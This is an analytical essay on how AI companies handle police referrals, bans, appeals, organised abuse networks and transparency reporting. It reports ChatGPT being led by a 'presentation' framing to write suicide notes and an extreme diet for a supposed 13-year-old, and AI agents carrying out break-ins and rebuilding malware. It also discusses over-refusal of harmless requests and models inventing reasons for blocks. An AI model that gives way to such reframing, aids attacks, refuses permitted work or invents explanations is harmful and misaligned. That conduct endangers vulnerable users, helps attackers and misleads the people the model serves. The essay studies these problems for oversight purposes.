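Giansante's comparisons are useful partly because they show how an AI company's position differs from a bank's or a therapist's. A bank's report normally goes to a specialist agency that screens large numbers of them, so a mistaken report rarely leads to a police visit. A therapist has met the patient and can ask what he meant. A reviewer at an AI company has only a transcript, perhaps translated, and will never speak to the user.

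### The case for reporting less

Most people flagged by mistake are novelists, angry teenagers, or people describing a violent thought because it frightens them. If users expect a chatbot to call the police, some will stop confiding in it. Those with something to hide can switch to an open-weight model on their own computer, where no company monitors their conversations, so a lower threshold for reporting may drive away a larger share of dangerous users than of harmless ones.

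A legal duty could also produce too many reports. Epoch Times' *Bill C-34's AI provisions*, an opinion piece, argues that the Canadian bill's unclear duties and penalties of up to 3% of global revenue would push AI companies into acting as go-betweens for the police. The bill is still changing, so the prediction may prove wrong, but the incentive to over-report is real. Amazon reported more than a million harmless files to NCMEC when it feared missing something. Mistakenly reporting a conversation to the police could do more harm, because it could frighten a family.

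If a company operating worldwide reports a conversation to the police, the result might be a welfare check in one country and a beating in another. A single threshold for every police force would therefore be a mistake. OpenAI hasn't said whether it considers which agency would receive the report.

The arguments for reporting less apply more strongly to sending thin evidence straight to the police than to having a qualified person review it. Solomon's talks with OpenAI reportedly included a plan for Canadian experts to assess flagged conversations before anyone decided whether to notify the police. Suppose such a panel received all 2,078 referrals from the middle row and passed on 90% of the real threats and 5% of the mistaken ones. The police would get 72 real threats and 100 mistaken ones. But the review would add eight missed threats and some delay, and people outside the company would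 see 2,078 private conversations.

This would also allow a better use of the word "imminent". It belongs in emergency law because imminent danger justifies acting before a court can. But Tumbler Ridge suggests that imminence is a poor test of whether a case deserves any attention. A threat of violence tomorrow should go to the police tonight, and a credible threat with no date could go to a panel this week.

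### When the danger is to the user

OpenAI's published rule on police referrals mentions only harm to others. When a user may hurt themselves, OpenAI relies mainly on ChatGPT, which offers local crisis lines, encourages the user to contact a professional or someone they trust, and in the most serious cases tells them to seek emergency help.

The number of users at risk of suicide makes it hard to refer them to the police. OpenAI's estimate implied that about 1.2 million people a week showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Referring just 1% of them would mean 12,000 referrals a week, against about 15 for violence. A better reason not to refer them is that the person at risk is already in the conversation, so the model can try to help directly, whereas it can't warn the target of a threat. Police officers may also be the wrong people to send, and the fear of a visit could silence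 the users who most need to talk.

OpenAI sometimes contacts a relative instead. A parent can link their account to a teenager's. If OpenAI's software and trained reviewers then detect possible signs of acute distress, OpenAI may notify the parent by email, text message or push notification. The parent gets only the information needed to keep the child safe and can't read the conversations. In April 2026, OpenAI said it would soon let adults name a trusted contact who could receive a similar notice.

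Notifying a parent or trusted contact is a milder step than sending the police, and a parent can check on a child within minutes. But the parent may be the cause of the distress. If a girl tells ChatGPT that her father hits her, a message to him could make things worse, so reviewers need to read enough of the conversation to know whom they would be telling. Adults can avoid this problem by choosing their own trusted contact, but the isolated users who worry companies most may have nobody to choose, or may not name a contact while they are well.

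The risks of suicide and violence also overlap. The Tumbler Ridge shooter killed herself, and the police had previously visited her home over self-harm. If one team handles suicide and another handles violence, each may see only half of the case and underestimate the danger.

### A private chat and a public threat

If a man posts "I'm going to kill Dr Lee on Friday" on the Facebook page of Dr Lee's clinic, Dr Lee can see it, the man's friends may know whether he is joking, and the post may itself be a crime. A moderator can see who replied and whether anyone joined in. Even if the man never meant it, he has frightened someone, and the police have something to act on.

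If he types the threat to ChatGPT instead of posting it, nobody is frightened. By itself, the message is also weaker evidence than the post, since it may be the first line of a short story. But a private chat can contain things he would never post, such as a question about when the clinic's staff go home, or three weeks of messages that mention Dr Lee more and more often. He also has no audience to impress, which makes bluster less likely, although plenty of people type things to a chatbot just to see how it responds.

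A reviewer should give less weight to a single violent sentence in a private chat than in a public post, and more weight to practical questions and persistence. The reviewer also can't see the user's life outside the chat. The Tumbler Ridge shooter, for example, posted photographs of guns on a forum for videos of real deaths and built a Roblox game that simulated a mall shooting. The police had her medical history, the alleged planning took place on Discord, and OpenAI had a few days of conversations from the previous summer.

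Unlike a moderator reading old posts, a chatbot can ask the user questions before any person reads the conversation. Asking "Is this for a story?" or "Do you have a gun at home?" might identify many of the users who are writing fiction. Users can lie in reply, and honest answers could become evidence against them, so a company should tell users who might see their answers before its model asks such questions.

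## Do user reports, warnings, bans and appeals still work?

Companies refer very few flagged users to the police. They warn or ban far more, and on social media they often do so after another user complains.

### Who is there to complain

A report brings a post to a moderator's attention and sometimes adds a fact the moderator couldn't have known. When the colleague in the earlier example reports the fake nude, she can tell Facebook that she is the woman in it and never agreed to it. Friends and strangers can report it too. Some reports are malicious, as when a group reports someone it wants to silence. But *I Cannot Write This Because It Violates Our Content Policy* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) points out that platforms rely heavily on users because software makes mistakes and moderators have too much to read.

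A private chat has no bystanders to report it. The only user may be the man who wanted the picture, or someone who is being harmed without realising it. For example, a man who believes his neighbours are spying on him has no reason to report a chatbot for agreeing.

AI companies therefore have to find most abuse themselves. Anthropic (2026) sent NCMEC 15,079 reports of suspected child exploitation in the first half of 2026, and 97% of them came from hash matching or a classifier.

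The people most likely to complain are often outside the chat, such as a mother who reads the chats on her son's phone or a colleague shown in a generated picture that has spread. They need a reporting form that doesn't require an account. When Gao and colleagues read the rules of 14 generative AI tools in late 2024, only five explained how to report harmful output in general. Six explained how to report copyright infringement, for which US law sets out a procedure.

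### Twenty reports from a 13-year-old

For its report *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, tested what happens when a ChatGPT user does complain. Its researchers posed as Mimi, a 13-year-old girl in Dublin, and held two conversations with ChatGPT on 16 September 2025, one about suicide and self-harm and one about eating disorders. When ChatGPT held back, they sometimes added that the material was for a presentation. It went on to write fictional suicide notes and a five-day diet of about 500 calories a day. The next day the researchers reported the 20 answers they considered most harmful, one at a time, through OpenAI's form for users in the EU.

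In the next two weeks Mimi received one email. It arrived after seven days, didn't identify the report it was answering, and gave no next steps.

The "19 out of 20" result is weaker evidence than it appears. All the reports came from one account on one day, so OpenAI may have treated them as a single complaint and answered it once. Even if they had been 20 independent tests, one reply would be consistent with a true reply rate as high as 25%. The researchers counted email replies, and OpenAI could have reviewed the answers without writing back. Some of the answers were also more guarded than a short description conveys. For example, ChatGPT warned that the diet was unsafe without medical supervision and offered a less extreme one. CCDH published no comment from OpenAI with the results, which are now more than a year old.

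The silence is still hard to excuse. When Facebook ignores a report, a harmful post may stay up for others to see. Mimi had already read ChatGPT's answers, so the reports were useful mainly for correcting the model and for noticing that she might be at risk. A 13-year-old who asks a chatbot for a goodbye note to her parents and then reports its answers about suicide may be in danger. A chatbot's reporting form should also alert the team that handles users at risk.

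### Penalties without an audience

A social media platform can remove a post, label it, or demote it so that fewer people see it. Labels and demotion depend on an audience. A private chat has none, so an AI company has to change what the user gets. It can answer only the safe part of a request, steer the conversation elsewhere, refuse, show a warning, end the chat, or suspend or ban the account.

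Gao and colleagues read the rules of 14 tools. Ten had rules that called for blocking or removing content, and three mentioned warnings. Except for certain illegal material, each tool's stated response was the same whichever content rule a user broke, whereas social platforms often respond differently to different violations, such as misinformation and copyright infringement.

OpenAI has since added more steps, some only for teenagers. In July, *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off* (Moon, 2026) reported that the company would tell parents with linked accounts when their child broke its rules on violence. The power to end chats that fixate on violence, described earlier, applies to users of all ages, according to *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026).

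A ban also affects people differently on generative AI than on social media. If Facebook bans the man, he loses an audience and contacts that he can't easily rebuild elsewhere, but if an image generator bans him, he can switch to another within minutes. An AI ban hurts most for someone who uses the service every day for work. Anthropic softens this a little by letting most users it bans for breaking its usage policy log in to export their data, according to its *Safeguards warnings and appeals*.

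### A warning and a day's pause

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced a new warning for ChatGPT users who look for child sexual abuse material. According to Newsroom America, the warning interrupts the attempt, explains the consequences and points the user towards help. OpenAI also removes the flagged conversation and pauses the account for 24 hours, but keeps specialist support available. If the user keeps trying, OpenAI may impose longer restrictions and eventually close the account or report the user to the authorities.

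The warning is less than three weeks old, so the best evidence comes from search engines and pornography sites. In 2013, Google and Microsoft said they would block searches for abuse images. Such searches then fell by nearly 70%, according to a study by Chad Steel of George Mason University that The Independent reported. Steel also found that people were still using search engines without filters. This mostly tested blocking, so it doesn't show what a warning achieves by itself.

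A trial on Pornhub in the UK, which began in March 2022, is closer to what ChatGPT now does. When someone searched for a banned term, a warning and a chatbot popped up, told them this was illegal, and directed them to Stop It Now, a service that helps people stop looking for abuse material. The list has more than 28,000 terms, according to the *reThink chatbot evaluation* from the Internet Watch Foundation, which worked on the project. The evaluation found that searches for abuse material fell. NWG Network, a British charity, reports that in 82% of the sessions that triggered a warning, the user did not trigger another.

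But a session is only one visit to the site, so someone who gave up and went to another site counted as a success, as did someone who came back the next day and searched again. *reThink Chatbot Evaluation* (Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues, 2024) also reports that the chatbot appeared 2.8 million times by August 2023 but led to only 1,656 requests for information or support, about one for every 1,700 appearances.

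Some offenders ignore warnings. In the interviews for *Pathways and Prevention for Indecent Images of Children Offending*, most participants said they had never seen a warning online. Those who had seen one said they closed the page or carried on. But the participants had been arrested, and people whom a warning had stopped early would be much less likely to end up in the study.

Companies now use such warnings on a large scale. The Lucy Faithfull Foundation, the charity behind Stop It Now, counted more than 70 million over two years on services including Google, Meta, OpenAI and TikTok, according to CARE's *70 million people warned about searches for child abuse material* (2026). Despite that title, the figure is the number of warnings, and one person can trigger many. Nominet's *More than 70 million attempts to access child sexual abuse imagery intercepted* quotes an Ofcom official who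 calls the warnings a core safety measure in the regulator's codes of practice.

OpenAI took advice from the foundation and from Joel Scanlan, who led the Pornhub evaluation. Its warning combines consequences with an offer of help. *Deterring Searches for Child Sexual Abuse Material on Google Search*, by Umbach, Hunt and colleagues, studies a revised notice that does the same. OpenAI's warning may deter people more strongly than Pornhub's did, because OpenAI can pause a user's account, whereas people can search Pornhub without one. OpenAI can also check whether the same account tries again a month later. If OpenAI published how often that happens, we would know much more than we do from counting sessions.

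A mistaken pause does more damage than a mistaken pop-up. A woman describing her own childhood abuse may use many of the same words as someone looking for abuse images. She would lose the conversation and most of her access for a day, possibly when she badly needed to talk, and might then struggle to show a reviewer what she had written. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have jointly commissioned guidance on how AI systems should respond when people disclose abuse, so they seem to recognise the difficulty.

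### What users say about the rules

For the first part of their study, Gao and colleagues collected 51 pages of rules and support articles from 14 US tools, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Midjourney, and sorted the contents by topic. Twelve tools made users responsible for what the model produced. Only five clearly explained how to appeal without going to court, and most of those appeals covered account restrictions, so a user whose request was wrongly blocked usually had no clear way to appeal. DreamStudio, an image generator that blurred pictures it flagged as inappropriate, told dissatisfied users to try a different prompt.

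For the second part, they searched Reddit forums about six of the tools for words such as "banned" and "appeal". They found 1,123 relevant posts about creative work and analysed a random sample of 130, along with their 3,839 comments. Users described many cases of the tools blocking pornography, scams or hate speech, and some users were glad. But users also complained about wrongful refusals. One said that an image generator wouldn't accept "headshot" in a request for a portrait. Another got a picture of two superheroes marrying but not of Batman marrying Catwoman.

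Users often got poor explanations. One asked for pencil sketches of foxes and found one of the four pictures censored, and ChatGPT couldn't explain why. As another user pointed out, the model may have no information about why a separate filter blocked an image, and will make up a reason if asked. On Facebook, a moderator's decision at least refers to a written rule. Users who can't tell which rule they broke can't avoid breaking it again, and one person stopped using the image generator for fear of more warnings.

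Appeals went badly too. A user OpenAI had banned over requests to its image generator wrote, "It took a solid 5 months to get my account back." At Midjourney, an appeal brought only a message that the AI moderator had flagged the prompt as probably breaking the rules.

These accounts are one-sided, and people with a grievance are more likely to post than people without one, so the posts can't show how often any of this happens. Gao and colleagues collected them in October 2024, and some of the tools have changed a lot since then. But the posts reveal a kind of harm missing from company figures, because people who give up on a tool don't file appeals.

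### What Anthropic's appeal figures can show

Anthropic publishes the number of accounts it bans, the number of appeals and the number of bans it reverses. The last two columns of the table are calculated from those figures.

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Reversals | Appeals as a share of bans | Reversals as a share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% |
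| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% |

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's bans rose almost eightfold and reversals about 25-fold. Anthropic may have made more mistakes as it banned more people, or its reviewers may have become more willing to admit them. The mix of bans may also have changed. Anthropic (2025) mentioned only violations of its usage policy in its first two sets of figures, and did so again that August. Since January 2026, it has also listed breaches of its terms of service and its rules on supported countries. It doesn't break the bans down by reason, so outsiders can't tell how many involved harmful use. Some appeals may also concern bans from an earlier period.

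The 42,000 reversals amount to 0.37% of the bans, but the published figures don't show what share of the bans were mistakes, because that also depends on how many wrongly banned users appealed. Suppose 57,000 of the bans, or 0.5%, were mistakes. If 80% of those users appealed and reviewers reinstated 92% of the ones who did, there would be about 42,000 reversals. If four times as many bans were mistakes (228,000, or 2%) but only 20% of those users appealed, the same reinstatement rate would again produce about 42,000 reversals.

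Banned users have many reasons not to appeal. Someone with a free account may find it easier to open another or switch to a different chatbot. Others may be embarrassed by what they wrote or expect nobody to read their appeal. Reviewers can also get an appeal wrong, especially if they see only the evidence that led to the ban.

Applying the 10.6% reversal rate to every ban, which would imply about 1.2 million mistaken bans, would be just as wrong. Users who know they did nothing wrong are presumably more likely to appeal. Many of the accounts whose owners didn't appeal may belong to spammers who opened them in bulk and don't care about losing any one of them.

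Money could affect who gets the benefit of the doubt. Anthropic estimated in a filing for its planned share sale that customers who broke its rules brought in 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026). The company loses a lot of money when it wrongly bans a large customer, but almost none when it wrongly bans a free user. It could measure its mistakes much better by re-examining a random sample of bans, including those that nobody appealed, and publishing separate results for free and paying users.

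## Can companies track repeat and organised abusers of AI models?

Banning one account does little to stop somebody who runs fifty. Social media companies learned this from spammers and propagandists who kept coming back, so they set up teams to investigate whole networks of accounts. AI companies now do much the same.

### Seven minutes on a Facebook page

*Removing Bad Actors on Facebook* (Gleicher, 2018) explains how Facebook found a network of 32 pages and accounts, which it removed on 31 July 2018. A year earlier, the company had disabled accounts run by the Internet Research Agency (IRA), a Russian organisation behind much of the abuse on Facebook around the 2016 US election. Staff were still following up thousands of leads from that case, and one led to a page called Resisters. A disabled IRA account had shared one of the page's events, and an IRA account had been an administrator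 of the page for seven minutes. Facebook removed all 32 pages and accounts on the same morning, about two weeks after identifying the first.

The Facebook page Resisters was advertising a protest against a far-right rally in Washington. Five genuine pages had agreed to co-host it, and more than 600 people said they would go. A moderator who judged the network's posts one at a time might have left many of them up. But the network had broken Facebook's rule against "coordinated inauthentic behavior", which means accounts working together to mislead people about who runs them. Gleicher (2019) argues in *How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms* that most of what such campaigns post isn't provably false and would be acceptable from people who were honest about who they were. By then Facebook had removed more than 50 networks in a year.

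Coordination alone can't be the offence, because political campaigns routinely ask supporters to post the same message. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, Facebook's definition therefore covers only coordination that uses fake accounts to mislead people.

Investigators connect accounts through several kinds of evidence, and each has innocent explanations.

| What the accounts share | Possible innocent explanation |
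|---|---|
| An internet address | A university, an office or a VPN (a service that hides a user's location) |
| A payment card | A family, or an agency that buys adverts for many clients |
| The times at which they were created or post | The same time zone or the same news story |
| Administrators, or a habit of reposting one another | Real activists who like the page |
| Text or pictures | People copying a popular post |

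Organised abusers try to remove these links. The 2018 network used VPNs and internet phone services and paid other people to run its adverts. Investigators therefore look for accounts connected by several links. It makes sense to ban these accounts together, because banning the first one would warn the rest, but the network keeps operating while investigators work. This delay is a bigger problem for an AI company, because its own model may be helping the network in the meantime.

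Finding out who is behind a network is harder still. Alex Stamos, then Facebook's chief security officer, described four kinds of evidence: political motives, signs of coordination with a known group, familiar methods, and technical traces. He thought Facebook shouldn't comment publicly on a government's motives, because it lacked an intelligence agency's sources. Another group could have copied the IRA's methods, which were widely known by 2018. Even the seven minutes proved little, since genuine political groups had also dealt with the IRA. Facebook didn't say who ran the network, but it could still remove it because its rule covered what the accounts did.

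### The paperwork of a scam operation

AI companies' threat reports look a lot like Facebook's. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026), published on 31 July, describes a case from Poipet, a Cambodian city known for compounds where gangs run online fraud:

1. WhatsApp, Meta's messaging service, gave OpenAI a lead.
2. OpenAI followed it to a coordinated network of ChatGPT accounts, which "very likely" came from Cambodia and were "likely" in or around Poipet.
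3. Investigators studied how the network used ChatGPT. Its members posed as lovers, investment experts, gambling companies and police officers. They had ChatGPT translate their messages and make pictures of forged documents and trading screens.
4. OpenAI banned the accounts, gave identifying details to other companies and the authorities, and took steps to make it harder for the scammers to return.

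The scammers had also used ChatGPT for office work. They kept records of workers' debts, fines and salary deductions, and made adverts for "chatter" jobs that promised flights and meals. Some conversations mentioned what seemed to be detention and escape attempts. A platform that saw only the messages sent to victims would probably have missed all of this. Some of the people typing those messages may themselves have been prisoners, and a ban doesn't help them, so what OpenAI told the authorities matters more to them.

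### Comments about electricity bills

In June, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) described two networks that probably came from China. Members of one wrote to ChatGPT in Chinese and asked for comments and comic strips, mostly in English, blaming data centres for rising electricity bills. They posed as Americans of various backgrounds. OpenAI doesn't allow access from China, so they used VPNs.

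The users also asked ChatGPT to polish their work reports, which set out their aims and how they hoped to avoid detection on Facebook. OpenAI concluded that they probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial government clients. It then found their comments and pictures on X. OpenAI could read the users' instructions for inventing an indignant American, whereas an investigator at a social media platform has to work out that such a person is fake.

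The second network produced cartoons and comments attacking American tariffs and technology policy. OpenAI connected it to another group of X accounts, which falsely claimed that ChatGPT users' data had been compromised. None of that group's posts seemed to come from ChatGPT, so OpenAI relied on public behaviour to make the link. The accounts reposted one another, and some from each group quoted the same stranger's post within a few hours. Those accounts all dated from late 2025 and had few or no followers. OpenAI can't see X's login records, so its evidence is weaker than what X could have gathered. But X seems to have suspended the accounts that quoted the post, without prompting from OpenAI.

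OpenAI has an interest in this case because it needs data centres and benefits if people associate complaints about them with China. The report does acknowledge that the operators were exploiting existing public concerns, and that most of the posts it found attracted little or no visible engagement. A campaign that hardly anyone noticed can't explain much of the opposition to data centres.

### When the model carries out the attack

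In computer crime, an AI company may see much more of the damage. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a spying operation that Anthropic links to Midnight Blizzard, a known Russian hacking group. The operator set up AI agents to research targets, carry out parts of the break-ins and rebuild malware whenever security products detected it.

Anthropic identified more than 20 targeted organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The operator stole over 300,000 national identity records from a government authority in North Africa. Anthropic could describe these events in detail partly because Claude had run commands on victims' systems.

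Case histories like this one can't show what is typical, and Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel. For a broader picture, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber abuse between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarised what each account had done and matched it to ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques maintained by the organisation MITRE, which gave 13,873 observations.

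They also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding together how threatening the user seemed, how much the model contributed, and the actual or possible impact. Traditional risk formulas multiply such factors, so someone who had built working malware but had no known victim would score zero. Adding them gives that person a score above zero. The score measures how worrying a case is but doesn't predict whether an attack would succeed.

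| Finding | Result |
|---|---|
| Accounts that used Claude to develop malware | 560 (67%) |
| Accounts that used it to evade defences | 84% |
| Accounts that used it to move through a network after breaking in | 54 (6.5%) |
| Median number of techniques per account | 16 |
| Medium risk or higher, first six months | 33.5% |
| Medium risk or higher, second six months | 56.1% |

Neither a user's skill nor the number of techniques they used was a good guide to risk. Skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the score, and the number of techniques had a correlation of 0.27. The highest-scoring user, who ran an espionage campaign that Anthropic exposed in November 2025, used 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk users. This user stood out by having Claude carry out many stages of the attack with little human help. A company that ranks suspects by counting their suspicious requests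 could therefore miss the most dangerous users.

The 54 accounts that moved through networks had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. Part of this difference seems to come from the scoring method, which gives that kind of activity a high weight.

The 832 accounts aren't a random sample of attackers either, because Anthropic had to catch them and know enough about them to classify what they did. They are a tiny fraction of the accounts it banned that year, and careful attackers who left little evidence are probably missing.

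Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise in risk. The odds that an account in the study was medium risk or higher rose from 0.50 (33.5 ÷ 66.5) to 1.28 (56.1 ÷ 43.9). For better detection to explain all of that rise, Anthropic would have had to become about two and a half times as good at catching and documenting the riskier accounts, relative to the others. That could happen in a year, but it seems more likely that some of the rise is real. The researchers also conclude that the number of attackers using AI is growing, but that needs other evidence, because a rising share of risky accounts doesn't show that there are more attackers.

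### Estimating the effect from outside

When Facebook removed the 2018 network, it knew that over 290,000 accounts followed at least one of the pages and that the operators had spent about $11,000 on adverts. It could also contact the roughly 2,600 people who had shown interest in the Washington protest. OpenAI can't tell from a chat whether anybody posted a comment, let alone who read it.

Investigators at AI companies can search the web for the text and pictures their models produced and see how people responded, but visible numbers such as follower counts can mislead them. OpenAI found an X account with 17,000 followers that was opened in 2014, used for three days and then left silent until mid-2024. It had probably been hijacked, so its followers may have had no interest in the campaign that was using it.

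OpenAI rates influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which has six categories for how far a campaign has spread. OpenAI put the tariff campaign in Category 1, which means activity on one platform with no sign of spreading further. Category 2 can mean posts on several platforms that few real people shared.

The operators' own messages are another source of evidence. In the Poipet case, OpenAI inferred from the scammers' messages that they may have been in contact with hundreds of people. Some messages mentioned victims who had lost thousands of dollars, but OpenAI couldn't confirm those losses.

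OpenAI relied heavily on such material again in October, when it exposed a Russian campaign in Latin America. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports for an unknown superior, and in most cases OpenAI didn't see them produce campaign material. The reports described a supposed research centre. Antoniuk (2026) writes in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that its local employees apparently did their research in good faith. OpenAI rated the operation Category 5, higher than any other it had disrupted.

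People reporting to a boss have good reason to exaggerate, so claims like these need outside confirmation, such as a news article that repeats the planted story. Even then, reaching a large audience doesn't prove that the story persuaded anyone. *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) describes whether foreign influence campaigns change public opinion as an open question that platforms can't settle with their data on views.

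### Coming back after a ban

A propagandist banned from ChatGPT can switch tools as easily as any other user and keep the same audience. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a probably Russian operation that returned after the company had banned it, this time to write prompts for what seemed to be other companies' video generators. Refusals have a similar limit. Digital Watch's *AI misuse exposed as OpenAI details global disinformation and scam networks* reports that when ChatGPT refused requests from accounts linked to Chinese law enforcement, related work continued with other tools.

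To catch banned users who return, a company can compare new accounts with banned ones, looking for the same kinds of links that connect accounts in a network. It can also compare the accounts' requests, since a scammer with a new phone and card may still paste in the same script. But these checks can fail, as OpenAI's did with the Tumbler Ridge shooter's second account, and they can't work on a model that someone runs privately.

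Some attackers avoid opening accounts. Anthropic's September report describes suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment. They stole keys that let companies' software use AI models, and one attacker used a stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. That activity would appear to come from a legitimate customer. Closing the customer's account would punish a victim, so the AI company has to cancel the key and warn its owner.

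Publishing a case can make the next one harder to find. Stamos expected the IRA to change its methods after Facebook named it, and he couldn't tell whether the 2018 network was an improved IRA or someone else. AI companies still have good reason to publish, because other companies may recognise the same people, but they can leave out details that would show banned users which mistakes exposed them.

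### What companies tell one another

The most developed exchange is Lantern, which the Tech Coalition runs to fight child sexual exploitation. A member that finds an offender can share "signals", such as a username, a web address or a file's hash, and other members can check their own services for matches. The Tech Coalition's *Lantern transparency report 2025* counts 31 members at the end of 2025 (28 technology companies and three financial institutions). Members shared 983,602 signals that year.

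Meta found a 17-year-old in Brazil who appeared to be coercing girls into producing abuse material, and shared Discord usernames and web addresses with other companies. Roblox used this information to find other accounts linked to a user it had already banned, and Discord banned further accounts. In another case, a tip from Meta led the payments company Block to find 18 accounts connected to suspected sales of abuse material. The companies that received Meta's information could not easily have found these users from their own records.

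The annual results are harder to interpret. The 2024 figures come from the Tech Coalition's *Lantern Transparency Report 2024*.

| Action taken by companies that received signals | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 102,082 | about 31,500 |
| Web addresses | 135,077 | 27,646 |
| Pieces of content | 7,048 | 17,778 |

Action against accounts fell by about 69%, even though the number of companies sharing signals rose from 8 to 15. The Tech Coalition notes a decline in signals about accounts, which may be part of the reason. These made up only 0.7% of all signals in 2025. Companies also report results voluntarily and are still changing how they count them, so the true figures could be higher and the fall may partly reflect how they report.

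Lantern has so far done little to track banned users of AI models. Its members shared 5,641 AI-related signals in 2025, but all were web addresses supplied by social media companies, most of them links to "nudify" services. The Tech Coalition planned to bring in more companies that offer AI products during 2026.

Platforms also share hashes of terrorist material through the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism. By early 2024, its database held over 2.3 million hashes of 408,000 distinct items, according to Kelley and colleagues. The hashes can help an AI company recognise an uploaded propaganda video, but not a new customer whom another company has banned.

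AI developers have their own channel in the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They agreed in March 2025 to share information about weaknesses in their models, threats to them and dangerous capabilities. The forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reports that members had exchanged such information, including collections of jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards). It gives no numbers or cases, so outsiders can't judge how much this has achieved.

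The agreement also seems to cover some abusers better than others. It defines threats as attempts to gain unauthorised access to models or to manipulate them, which doesn't obviously include a romance scammer who uses ChatGPT as a translator. In April, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three companies were using the forum to detect Chinese competitors who extract a model's answers to build their own models. The companies have an obvious commercial reason to cooperate against such competitors, but less reason to spend money helping a rival get rid of a scammer.

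### Mistakes on a shared list

A user wrongly banned by one company can go elsewhere, but if that company shares the accusation with others, several services may close the user's accounts without the user knowing where the accusation came from. Lantern now includes payment companies, so a mistake could also leave someone unable to send money.

Lantern's rules are meant to prevent this. A signal can't trigger an automatic ban, and a company that receives a signal must find a violation of its own policies before it acts. In 2023 the consultancy BSR assessed the program's risks to privacy, free expression and equal treatment in its *Tech Coalition Human Rights Impact Assessment of the Lantern Program*. BSR warned that some smaller members might not be able to review every signal by hand. Some participants also told BSR that signals often arrived without the context needed to verify them. The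 assessment took place before Lantern was fully running, and the Tech Coalition has since tightened its labelling and added precautions for signals about offenders who are children.

A company can delete a signal it shared by mistake, but that doesn't by itself reopen accounts that other companies have closed. An error can also seem to be confirmed if one company wrongly flags a man, a second bans him because of that signal, and the first then treats the ban as evidence against him. In the Brazilian case, though, some of Meta's signals matched accounts that Roblox and Discord had already removed. Those removals do support Meta's signals, because the two companies made their decisions before seeing them.

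AI companies should be especially careful about sharing the names of people they ban for what they typed. As with referrals to the police, some of those people will have been writing fiction, and the company that receives a name may never see the conversation. Sharing names could shut a harmless writer out of every major chatbot. The case for sharing is much stronger for a network like the one in Poipet, where dozens of forged documents and scripts support the same conclusion and another company can search its own records for them.

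## What should an AI company's transparency report count?

Outsiders know almost nothing about an AI company's bans, its police referrals or the accusations it shares with others, except what the company publishes. Social media companies faced distrust for the same reason and responded with regular transparency reports. AI companies have copied several of the figures in those reports, but not always the ones that suit generative AI.

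### What platforms count

The simplest figure is the number of items removed, but it is easy to misread. A platform that removes twice as many posts as last quarter may have had twice as much abuse or just a better classifier.

Platforms also publish the share of removed items that they found before any user complained. Suppose a site has 1,000 abusive posts. Its software finds 95, users report another 5, and nobody notices the other 900. The site can truthfully announce that it found 95% of what it removed, although its software found less than a tenth of the abuse. The share also rises if users give up on reporting.

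Appeal figures leave out wrongly punished users who never appeal. Counts of government requests mostly measure how active the police are, and one request can cover several accounts. In the second half of 2025, for example, OpenAI received 224 requests for non-content data, meaning account details rather than messages. It disclosed data in response to 146 of them, covering 307 accounts.

Prevalence is the best guide to what a platform missed:

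prevalence = views of violating content ÷ all views

Prevalence counts views, so a post that a million people saw weighs far more than one that ten people saw. But Facebook's rate of seven or eight views in 10,000 for nudity could mean that everyone sees a little or that a few people see a lot. Prevalence also depends on the platform's rules, so it falls when a platform allows something it used to ban, even if people see the same posts.

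### When there is nothing to remove

If Facebook takes down a fake nude, it can count one item removed. If an image generator refuses to make the picture, there is no item to count. The company could count refusals instead, but a man who rewords his request 40 times and is refused each time would add 40 to the total, even though no picture was ever made. The total would also include requests that were refused by mistake.

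Suppose a chat assistant receives 10 million requests in a week, with these invented results.

| Request | Model complies | Model refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Harmless | 9,990,000 | 5,000 |

The company should publish three rates: 1 in 10,000 responses was harmful, 20% of harmful requests succeeded, and the model refused 0.05% of harmless requests. It should publish them together because a model that refuses more of everything will do better on the first two and worse on the third. The total number of blocked requests, 9,000, is less useful because it includes 5,000 harmless ones.

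The first rate is the nearest equivalent of a platform's prevalence:

prevalence = violating responses in a random sample ÷ all responses in the sample

Prevalence, the share of responses that are harmful, can mislead when a company is growing fast, because it can fall while the number of harmful responses stays the same. Suppose a company's products give 10 million responses a week, of which 1,000 are harmful. If it launches a coding tool that adds 10 million harmless responses a week, prevalence halves from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000, but users still get 1,000 harmful responses. Companies should therefore report prevalence separately for each product. They should also report it separately for each rule, because a combined figure counts a rude poem as much as instructions for making a nerve agent.

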